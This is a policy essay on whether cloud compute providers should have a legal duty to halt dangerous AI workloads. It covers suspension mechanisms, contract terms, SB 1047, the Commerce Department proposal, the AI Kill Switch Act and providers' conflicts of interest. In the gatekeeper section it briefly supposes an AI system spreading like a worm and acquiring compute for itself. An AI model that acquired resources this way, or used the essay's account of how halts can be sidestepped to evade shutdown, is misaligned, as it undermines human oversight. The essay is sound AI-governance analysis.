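# Should cloud compute providers have a legal duty to halt customers' dangerous AI workloads?

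## What compute providers control and what it means to halt a workload

Cloud computing means renting out computers over the internet. Customers pay for the time they use, and the owner of the data centre handles power, cooling, networking and repairs. Much of the world's AI runs on rented machines, since few organisations can afford to build a data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips. A *compute provider* is a company that rents out hardware on which customers train or run AI models. A *developer* is the organisation that builds a model, and a *workload* is a computing task that a customer runs on rented machines.

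A cloud provider owns the machines its customers use, so it could stop a dangerous AI system by cutting off the customer's access to them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have legal obligations of their own, and that their roles should include enforcing rules against AI developers. How much a legal duty to halt dangerous workloads could achieve depends on what a provider controls and what stops when it acts.

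### Who rents from whom

The best-known large providers, which the industry calls hyperscalers, are Amazon (through its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services or AWS), Microsoft and Google. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale concentrate on AI chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents from both groups. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company. Not all cloud spending buys AI chips. Anthropic's $11.6 billion deal with Akamai, described in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026), is for ordinary processors, so a very large contract does not by itself show that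 a customer is doing very large training runs.

The two roles overlap a good deal. Google develops the Gemini models, rents chips to Anthropic, and rents computing capacity from Musk's AI lab xAI, as Alderson (2026) recounts in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. Meta develops models and owns data centres, but also buys capacity from CoreWeave. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would take the site's entire capacity while xAI, by then part of SpaceX, continued at a second site. If SpaceX had to decide whether to halt a workload at Colossus 1, it would therefore be judging a direct competitor's work. Heim and colleagues also count firms that supply computing power only to their own staff as compute providers, so that a company cannot escape a rule by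 calling its usage internal.

### Training, inference and two kinds of rental

Training uses data to produce a model, which is stored as files of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question or to operate a software agent. Training a leading model is a single large job. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described it as occupying tens of thousands of chips that had to be in the same place. Hardware fails often at that scale, so developers regularly save the state of the run in files called checkpoints. Inference is far easier to split up, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, and a developer can run thousands of copies across several providers.

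How much a provider knows about a customer's workload depends on the service it sells. Under *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), the provider rents out physical or virtual machines, and the customer chooses what software to install. The provider controls the electricity, the network, the storage and the login. It knows who pays, for how many chips and for how long, and it can infer a little about the workload from signals such as power draw. It does not ordinarily know which model is on the machines or what the model is doing. AWS promises in its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, not to access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

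In a *managed model service*, such as Amazon's Bedrock, the provider loads the model's weights onto its own servers and runs the model on requests from customers. The provider therefore knows which model handles each request and which account sent it. Heim and colleagues excluded these services from their definition of a compute provider, though they noted that similar measures could help if governments wanted to regulate them.

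Much AI use that looks like renting a hosted model is, for the cloud provider, only the rental of computing capacity. A business that buys access to Claude directly from Anthropic uses a model that Anthropic hosts on another company's chips. That company has no contract with the business and sees only Anthropic's account.

### Five ways to halt

The mildest step is to *refuse new capacity*, which leaves existing workloads running. Heim and colleagues give the example of a rule that bars providers from supplying computing power for training above a certain scale until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. A refusal takes effect when the customer next asks for machines, which could be within the hour for a start-up that rents on demand, or a year or more away for a developer with reserved capacity.

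Ending a lease under its ordinary commercial terms is similar to refusal and is a reasonable way to part with a customer, but it is too slow to be useful in an emergency. The Colossus 1 lease had a base term of 180 days, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, interprets Anthropic's November share-offering documents as showing two SpaceX agreements by then, the first of which could end in early April 2027 at the soonest.

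*Slow or shrink the job.* The provider withdraws some of the machines or limits the traffic between them. Heim and colleagues suggest this as a holding measure while someone investigates. Inference capacity falls roughly in proportion to the machines removed. But the chips in a large training run work in step and constantly exchange results, so removing some of them, even if the provider only means to slow the run, usually stalls the whole job until the developer restarts it from a checkpoint on a smaller cluster.

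A provider can stop a single workload by shutting down the machines running it. With virtual machines, this takes one command to the management software, and the job ends within seconds or minutes. A model that was serving users stops responding, and a training run loses its progress since the last checkpoint. The checkpoints and weights remain in storage, so the customer can restart the job from the same account unless the provider also blocks that account from starting new machines.

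Only the operator of a managed model service can *disable one hosted model*. It does this by refusing requests for the model, from one customer or from all of them, and the refusal takes effect almost immediately. The service's other models and any customers it hasn't blocked are unaffected. All copies elsewhere keep working, including the developer's own, those on other clouds and, if the developer has published the weights, an unknown number on private machines. A developer with as many suppliers as Anthropic could lose its place on one managed service and still serve the same model from other companies' chips.

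*Suspending the account* stops everything the customer runs with that provider. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google can suspend a single project, a user's access to all of their cloud projects, or a billing account and every resource attached to it. Workloads shut down, the customer loses access, and the project's owner receives an email explaining how to appeal. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and finishes deleting it about 30 days later, although some stored files are deleted sooner. When AWS ends a contract altogether, it normally leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days, but it doesn't promise to do so if it terminated for cause or at a government's request.

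Account suspension is the only one of these measures that also blocks the developer's access to weights and checkpoints stored with the provider, so it is the most effective against a developer who would otherwise restart the job. It deletes nothing at first, and the developer can still use any copies it keeps on its own disks or with another company. Suspension is also the least selective measure. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by usage. A provider that suspended Anthropic's account over one worrying training run would also interrupt service to any of those businesses that Anthropic served from that provider's machines.

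### Cutting off a customer and cutting off a model

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues assessed what providers could technically do, and their findings already showed this difference in precision. They judged account-level enforcement "highly feasible" and noted that it was widely used. Model-level enforcement means withdrawing service from a particular model, or from one that is behaving dangerously. Their example was an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. They found this kind of enforcement "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data" on rented raw machines, though they thought further technical work might change that.

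The obstacle they identified is mostly a lack of knowledge. If the developer, or an authority with good evidence, tells the provider which machines are running the dangerous job, the provider can switch off those machines and leave the rest alone. But it cannot look across a customer's ten thousand chips and pick out the dangerous model. A duty to find that model unaided would therefore require much more of providers than a duty to act on precise information from outside, which they can already do.

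This contractual obstacle has hardly changed since 2024. Heim and colleagues reported then that providers would not look at customer data without permission unless the health of the system or the law required it, and AWS's 2026 agreement makes much the same commitment. The market has changed more. Where one developer leases an entire data centre, as at Colossus 1, the provider can easily tell which customer is using which machines. But withdrawing access has become a blunter measure, because withdrawing that site would stop every workload on its 220,000 chips, dangerous or not.

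### The right to suspend

Providers can already halt a customer without a new law. Under its standard agreement, AWS may suspend any or all services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that a customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". It may also suspend them over possible liability, suspected fraud, material breach or unpaid bills. AWS may end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include requests that fall short of a formal order.

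Other providers have given themselves similar powers. Google tells its cloud customers that it may suspend them "without any advance warning" if a violation creates an emergency security issue. Microsoft can suspend a service while a customer is violating its acceptable use policy, with notice "when reasonable", according to a copy of the Microsoft Cloud Agreement posted by a reseller. CoreWeave "reserves the right to take remedial action" even against uses that its *Acceptable Use Policy* does not specifically describe. That policy dates from September 2021, before the boom in AI chatbots. The largest customers negotiate their own contracts, but these can carry similar rules. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, for example, includes an acceptable use policy as an exhibit.

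It is less clear how well these clauses cover dangerous AI workloads. AWS's suspension clause lists grounds suited to an ordinary hosting business. They clearly cover a customer who attacks other people's computers, but may not cover a developer that is training a model with dangerous capabilities, has broken no law and pays its bills. To suspend that developer, the provider would have to argue that an unreleased model is a security risk to third parties. A provider that suspends a customer without good grounds may be sued, so the precise wording matters. In Computer Weekly's 2019 article *Cutting the cord*, technology lawyer Emma Wright said that a supplier effectively needs an express term describing when it may terminate, and that even a supplier with absolute discretion under its contract would still have to act reasonably.

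Musk has claimed a power explicitly tied to AI harm. In posts that the programmer Willison reproduces, he wrote that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", the latter phrase quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*. Roytburg reports that the press release omitted this condition and that the contract may or may not include it. The condition also has no stated test for harm, and no one other than SpaceX is named to judge whether harm has occurred.

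AWS's customer agreement places something close to a duty to halt on its customers. A customer that learns that one of its own users has caused a breach of the agreement must suspend that user immediately. The agreement says that AWS itself "may" suspend, which permits AWS to act but does not require it to.

That choice of verb gives the company a right to halt a workload but no duty to do so, and the company has its own reasons to decide either way. An analyst whom Roytburg interviewed expected the original Colossus 1 lease to bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, which is a strong reason to leave a troubling workload alone. Rivalry with the tenant could also be a reason to halt a harmless one.

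## Four kinds of duty to halt, and what laws and bills have required

A law could turn that permission into an obligation in several ways, some much more demanding than others. A duty to keep a working off switch would add little burden, because a data centre operator needs one anyway to deal with faults, hackers and unpaid bills. Searching customers' workloads for dangerous AI would require expertise that a hosting business has never needed, and information that it mostly doesn't have.

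### The four duties

A *capability duty* requires a provider to be able to halt any customer's workload promptly, but not ever to do so. An *order duty* requires it to halt a workload when a court or public authority tells it to. A *notice duty* begins once the provider has specific and credible information that a workload is dangerous. In its strict form, the provider must halt the workload; in its milder form, the provider must investigate and decide whether to halt it. A *monitoring duty* requires the provider to look for dangerous workloads itself and halt any it finds.

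| Duty | What triggers it | Who judges the danger | What the provider must know | What the penalty attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Renting out enough computing power to fall under the law | Nobody | Which machines each customer is using | Having no working means of halting, even if nothing goes wrong |
| Order | A valid order | The court or authority | Which account or machines the order covers | Disobeying the order, or obeying it late |
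| Notice | Specific and credible information of danger | The person giving notice and, in the milder form, the provider | What the notice alleges, and enough about the customer to check it | Ignoring the notice or, in the milder form, failing to investigate it properly |
| Monitoring | Nothing in particular, since the duty is continuous | The provider | What each workload is doing and whether that is dangerous | Missing a danger that a reasonable search would have found, or finding it and leaving it running |

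An inspector could test compliance with a capability duty in an afternoon by asking the provider to shut down a dummy account and timing the shutdown, without having to decide what makes an AI system dangerous. But the duty achieves little by itself, because a provider that can shut down workloads quickly complies in full even while a dangerous model runs on its machines.

An order duty also doesn't require the provider to assess the AI, because a judge or an agency has already done so. But the order has to name an account or a set of machines. An order requiring a company that rents out raw machines to halt "the model responsible" would in practice impose a monitoring duty that nobody had decided to create. The provider may also have to wait months for a decision, even if it could act within seconds.

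Notice duties are probably the hardest to draft, because they depend heavily on what counts as credible. Most drafters would want a notice to count if it came from a developer's own safety engineer and included an account number, test results and a description of what the model has been doing, but few would want an anonymous email about a competitor's training run to have the same effect. Under the strict form, anyone who can write a convincing notice can get a workload stopped. The milder form guards against this, but the provider then needs staff who can assess, for example, a claim that a model could help someone make a pathogen. A court reviewing the provider's decision would look mainly at how carefully it had investigated.

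No monitoring catches every dangerous workload, so a law requiring it would have to penalize providers for careless monitoring rather than for every workload they miss. Unless a regulator set the standard in advance, a provider would learn what counted as careless only after something had gone wrong.

Some of these duties entail others, but not the reverse. A provider that must obey orders to halt a workload needs the ability to halt it, and one that must look for danger can hardly ignore a credible tip. But a provider required only to have the ability to halt workloads may ignore the tip, and one required only to obey orders may wait for an order.

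Legislators have also written rules for compute providers about identifying customers, keeping records and reporting large training runs. The information can help an authority decide whether to order a halt, but a provider can comply with all of these rules without halting a workload.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed the best-known bill in this area in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill's text is in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies. Most of the bill would have regulated the developers of "covered models". Until 2027, these would have been models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, as well as expensive adaptations of such models.

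Section 22604 applied instead to "a person that operates a computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster as machines linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, able in theory to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and usable for training AI. The slowest cluster that met this definition, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the computing threshold for a covered model. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum. At the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume in one of their estimates, the same cluster would take about 34 days.

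The section took effect when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then needed written policies and procedures for six things:

- obtaining the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- checking the information and repeating the assessment each time a customer came back for that much computing power;
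- keeping the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times;
- keeping records of all this for seven years and giving them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- having the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control.

The last item was a capability duty, but section 22604 did not specify when the operator should use the capability. It also required no action based on the assessment of what the customer intended. An operator that concluded that a customer was about to train a covered model did not have to refuse the business, tell the state or ask whether the developer had met its own obligations under the bill. Even if the operator learned that the developer had no safety plan, it could have kept renting out the machines without breaching section 22604.

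A developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the bill required its safety protocol to describe "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer had to follow the protocol as written and publish a redacted copy. When shutting down, it had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill required none of this of the cluster operator. Leaving out the infrastructure requirement seems odd, since the operator's shutdown is broader and covers any resources running the customer's models, including small models that the bill did not otherwise regulate.

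The bill didn't describe a procedure for courts to order an operator to halt a workload. It let the Attorney General sue over violations of the bill and ask a court for an injunction, but an operator with a working shutdown switch would not have committed a violation. Section 22604 can still be read charitably as preparing for a duty to halt on a court's order, because a judge facing a developer that would not stop might have found the data centre's switch useful.

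The penalties for cluster operators were small. AGORA's text gives a maximum of $50,000 for an operator's first violation of section 22604 and $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations taken together. A covered training run cost at least $100 million by definition, so the first penalty was at most 0.05% of the run's cost. The bill also set larger penalties, which seem meant for developers, since cluster operators had a separate scale. These applied to violations that caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They went up to 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% after that, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model.

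Besides the fine, the Attorney General could claim damages from the operator, including punitive damages. A $50,000 fine might have been enough to enforce a capability duty, because large providers can already suspend an account within minutes and would mostly have had to write down and rehearse what they already do. The same fine would be close to useless for enforcing a duty to halt, since a provider would weigh it against losing a $100 million customer.

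### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, some months before California's vote, the US Department of Commerce proposed a federal rule for American IaaS providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) draws on two executive orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 about AI. The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, so its identification requirements stopped applying to an account once the provider had established that the customer and its main owners were American.

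The first part of the rule required a know-your-customer scheme like those banks run. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider had to collect the name, address, means of payment and contact details of the customer and of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, and verify their identities. The provider had to keep these records for two years after the account closed. The scheme had to include a procedure for closing accounts, but only for customers whose identity the provider could not establish.

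The second part required a provider to report to the department within 15 days if it knew of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce was to define the technical threshold in later notices. The report had to estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and end dates, identify the chips and describe how the customer would protect the finished weights from theft. The department could then ask for more information. Nobody had to pause the training run in the meantime, and a provider that had filed its report could lawfully let the run finish.

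The reporting rule required each provider to certify its compliance every year and describe the tools it used to detect reportable training runs. The department plainly expected providers to monitor for these runs, but the rule only required them to report any they found, not to halt them.

#### Special measures

Section 7.307 of the proposal comes closest to a duty to halt. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit American providers from opening or maintaining accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreign persons in a particular country, or set conditions on those accounts. A ban on maintaining accounts would have required a provider to cut off existing customers. This is an order duty. The Secretary would judge the danger, while the provider would need to know only which of its accounts the order covered, and it would be penalized for continuing to serve them.

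The Secretary could act only on narrow grounds and through a slow procedure. To act against a person, she needed reasonable grounds to believe that the person had a pattern of using American cloud services for "malicious cyber-enabled activities", or of offering them to others for that purpose. To act against a country, she had to find a significant number of such users or sellers there. She had to consult at least six other senior officials, including the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense, and weigh the competitive harm to American providers and to legitimate business. Then she had to publish her reasons in an unclassified document. The measure lapsed after 365 days unless she extended it.

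Even then, no provider had to act until 180 days after the decision. A customer could complete two consecutive 90-day training runs after the Secretary's decision before any provider had to close the account. That delay may be tolerable when the target is a hosting company that habitually shelters criminals, but it makes the power nearly worthless against a single dangerous workload.

The grounds also concerned past conduct, so section 7.307 would not have covered a foreign laboratory with a clean record, however dangerous its next model looked. Heim and colleagues pointed out that no existing authority explicitly required providers to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might be used maliciously in the future, and that these powers did not cover risks from models developed within the United States.

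#### Resellers and the voluntary programme

The proposal did contain a notice duty, but it concerned foreign resellers, which buy American cloud capacity and sell it on. If a provider received evidence that a reseller was not verifying its customers, or was making no honest effort to prevent cyberattacks, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. A similar clause required the provider to suspend a reseller that failed to report large training runs and still did not comply after a warning. These duties applied without a government order. However, they mostly depended on whether the reseller had done its checks and sent in its reports, which a cloud company can judge much more easily than whether a model is dangerous.

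Under the proposal, a provider could ask Commerce for an exemption from the customer identification rules, though not from the reports on AI training, if it ran a programme for detecting and responding to "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious cyber activity. The responses listed in AGORA's text include suspending the account, contacting the customer, notifying the police and deciding that no response is warranted, so a provider that chose to monitor kept its discretion over whether to halt.

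The penalties were much heavier than California's. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $100 million rental contract, the maximum would be $200 million, which is 4,000 times the maximum under SB 1047 for a cluster operator's first violation. Wilful violations were crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A penalty that rises with the size of the contract suits an order duty, because a provider that defies the order does so to keep the contract.

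#### What became of the proposal

Commerce had not finalised the rule when AGORA collected the text in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed by December 2026, so the rule does not yet bind anyone. Its reporting requirement for large training runs came from the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls that order "now-repealed". The customer identification scheme and the special measures came from an older order, which relies on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The president extended that emergency in March 2026, and it now runs to April 1, 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could therefore probably still finalise those two parts.

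### Compute providers as enforcers

Heim and colleagues wanted a scheme that also covered domestic developers and dealt specifically with frontier AI. They give compute providers four roles: securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers report and enforcing the rules. They insist on separating verification from enforcement. A provider might halt a workload based on police intelligence that its own checks could not have produced. It might also discover a violation and only report it, leaving the regulator to decide what to do.

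The paper names three situations in which it might be desirable to stop or prevent a run. In the first, the customer has used more computing power than its approval allows. In the second, the developer is on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations subject to special export restrictions. In both cases the provider would compare a number or a name with an official document, so the rule would work like an order issued in advance. In the third, however, a deployed model is "actively causing harm", and somebody has to decide that the harm is real and that this model is the cause. The paper does not settle whether that should be the provider or the regulator.

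Since providers can already cut off customers, the missing pieces in this scheme are legal. Heim and colleagues list three:

1. formal rules for when developers may and may not have computing power at a given scale;
2. formal channels of communication between providers and regulators;
3. a clear division of roles and authority between government and industry.

The rules on access matter most, because they determine which kind of duty the provider has. If a developer needs a licence for a large training run, the provider can ask to see it. Without licences or some other official test, the provider would have to judge for itself whether the run was acceptable, and this kind of enforcement scheme is supposed to spare it that burden. American law has not supplied such a test since 2024. Developers in some states must publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't need a permit to train.

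In an emergency, formal channels between regulators and providers may matter as much as the legal power to order a halt. A provider that receives an urgent call to shut down a major customer has to know that the caller is from the regulator and has the authority to ask. It also needs a contact at the regulator to call if it spots something alarming itself. With a clear division of roles, the provider would know whether it may act before that contact replies.

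Heim and colleagues also call for a process of appeal and corrective action, and for regulation of the providers themselves, possibly through licences. They worry most about companies that are both developer and provider, or that have close financial ties to the developer they host, because both sides then gain from false reports and fast progress. They suggest extra external scrutiny for these companies, and perhaps a whistleblower scheme. They do not present their proposal as ready to implement. As a legal scheme, it is best described as an order duty with enough verification to show when a customer has broken a rule.

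### The law at the end of 2026

None of the main AI safety laws of 2025 and 2026 requires a compute provider to halt a customer's dangerous workload. The prominent federal bills are also about developers, according to their sponsors and press reports.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no equivalent of section 22604, so it lacks even a duty to be able to shut a customer down. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also place their duties on large frontier developers. These laws give a company such as Google obligations for the models it builds, but do not make it responsible for stopping models that its cloud customers build.

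The European Union's AI Act gives a company that only rents out machines no duty to halt a customer's training run. The Act places many duties on "providers", but it defines a provider as the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, but this power does not extend to a company that only rents out the machines.

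The bill in Congress closest to the subject is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026. It combines a capability duty with an order duty. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the bill is meant for firms earning $500 million from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train.

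Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Secretary, after determining that a "covered incident has occurred", order the company concerned to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order might affect them. Preserving the weights keeps evidence and makes the order reversible. Because the power depends on an incident having occurred, it would not, on its face, cover a training run that looks dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone.

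The bill sets different penalties for breaching the two duties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum as $2 million a day for lacking the capability and $20 million a day for defying an order. Both penalties grow until the company complies, whereas SB 1047 set its penalties per violation.

If a developer refused to comply, the government's means of enforcement under the bill would be the fine. The sponsors do not describe a second order to the company whose machines run the model. A cloud company that runs other developers' models in a managed service might be a harder case, because it earns money from models it didn't train and can disable them. Whether the bill covered it would depend on how the final definition of a covered company treated that income.

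Other federal proposals also focus on the developer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and allow the government to block unsafe models. A bipartisan bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would require frontier developers to publish safety reports and submit to audits, with civil penalties of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's own draft, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model, and would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The proposals differ over who should judge the danger and how severe it must be. A cloud provider could still become involved if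 an agency blocked a model and its developer kept it running on rented machines, but Congress has not drafted provisions for that case. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027.

One federal rule already gives some data centres a strong reason to cut off certain customers if they can't get a licence to keep serving them. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that were already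 providing that much to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions".

That rule is powerful, but it applies based on where the customer is headquartered. It covers a Chinese firm training a harmless translation model above the threshold, but not an American firm training a dangerous model. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on access to American technology. Congress has also considered bills on remote access to chips, which likewise concern which customers a provider may serve.

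Officials therefore have no power designed specifically to halt a dangerous domestic workload. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the main emergency statute behind the cloud proposals covers transactions with foreign persons, and that the Defense Production Act, which the government used to demand information from AI companies, falls short of a continuing system of oversight. Cloud companies must still obey ordinary court orders, but a court needs a legal ground to issue one, and training a dangerous model is not in itself unlawful. An official who learned of such a run could ask the provider to stop it. AWS's standard terms would let it terminate the customer's contract immediately to comply with such a request, but it would also be free to refuse.

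## The argument for making providers halt dangerous workloads

Supporters of a legal duty want to take away the provider's freedom to refuse. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The provider controls the machines and can stop them.
2. It can act when the developer will not or cannot.
3. The most dangerous systems need so much computing power that a few providers host most of them.
4. Without a legal duty, providers will halt workloads too rarely, because they lose revenue by halting while other people bear most of the harm.

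Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out an influential theory of when the law should enlist a third party to prevent wrongdoing. A gatekeeper, in this theory, is a private party that can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding its cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty, which in plainer words are:

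- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it;
- the gatekeeper has too little private reason to step in;
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else might serve it;
- legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burdens that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties. The four premises cover most of these considerations, but not detection.

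### Control of the machines

Cloud providers keep control of the hardware they rent out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that a provider can shut off rented computing power at any stage, whereas a seller cannot take back an exported chip or control its use once it has left the country.

This control doesn't extend to machines that a developer owns and runs on its own premises, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. For now, it still covers the two best-known independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that they own very little of the hardware they use. But both are reportedly interested in owning more, and Epoch AI says that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's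 AI chips in 2026. A law that covered only companies renting out chips could miss a site where the developer owns the chips and another company runs the building. California's SB 1047 handled this better, since it applied to whoever "operates a computing cluster".

### When the developer will not or cannot stop

A developer may fail to stop a dangerous workload because it is itself the wrongdoer, has lost control of its model, or profits from continuing. Kraakman's condition about deterrence fits some of these cases better than others.

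The argument applies best to deliberate wrongdoers. *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) applies Kraakman's conditions to personal data and lists the people against whom penalties work poorly, namely those who can't be identified or found, are abroad, or have few assets. A criminal group running a stolen model on rented machines could fit all of these descriptions, which may leave the provider as the only party a court can reach.

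Penalties also can't deter software. Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an AI system might behave like a computer worm and acquire computing power for itself, and they wanted providers to check that each customer was a legitimate legal entity. If the system is running on its developer's account, the developer will usually want the provider's help, and a reliable emergency contact may do more good than a threat of punishment. The case for a duty is stronger when a copy is running on an account opened under a false name, because no responsible customer can ask the provider to halt it.

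The developer that profits from continuing is the hardest case to assess. Hu points out that an established organisation has a reputation to protect, assets to lose and employees who might report it. Ordinary penalties should therefore deter a large AI company from much misconduct. They work less well when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, since it cannot pay more than that. They may not work at all on managers who wrongly believe their model is safe.

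Kraakman's theory also concerns misconduct, whereas training a dangerous model is mostly lawful in the United States. A provider would therefore often have to estimate how dangerous a workload is when the customer is breaking no law.

### Providers that own part of the developer

A provider is most useful as a second decision-maker if its interests differ from the developer's, but often they don't. Five leading developers used computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, which have wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 48% of it. The other 52% was used by AI labs that are now part of Google, Meta and SpaceX, all of which own large numbers of chips. When such a lab uses its parent's machines, a duty on the provider would fall on the company that is already deciding whether to continue.

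Renting from someone else doesn't remove the problem. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic's main providers rent it chips, resell its models, sell rival AI and own part of the company. At the offering price of $83 a share, their stakes were worth more than $300 billion. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon's stake is 14.7% and Google's is 13.7%, and Amazon's would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its remaining loan notes. Microsoft, another provider, was in a group of suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares.

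A provider that halted Anthropic's work would therefore risk losing rent, income from reselling the models and part of the value of its investment. Resale through cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If a halt cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, Amazon and Google would together lose about $30 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act proposes fining developers who defy an order $20 million a day, and a fine at that rate would take about four years to reach $30 billion.

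The shareholdings give the cloud companies little formal control. Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders was due to hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). So Amazon probably couldn't order Anthropic to continue a risky training run, but it would still lose money if it stopped one.

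Legislators could respond with independence rules. American rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and a similar rule for compute providers would remove the conflict. But it would force Amazon and Google to sell holdings worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so Congress seems unlikely to pass it. A milder rule could give decisions about halting to a unit that doesn't report to the sales or investment teams. That would reduce everyday pressure, but the unit's staff would still work for a company that owns shares in its customer.

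*Outside checks* look more promising, because they also work when the developer and the provider are one company. An inspector could review both decisions to halt and decisions to leave a suspicious workload running. Review is needed even where there is no conflict of interest. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, studied laws that make private firms police other businesses and warned that a badly designed scheme creates "unaccountable authority".

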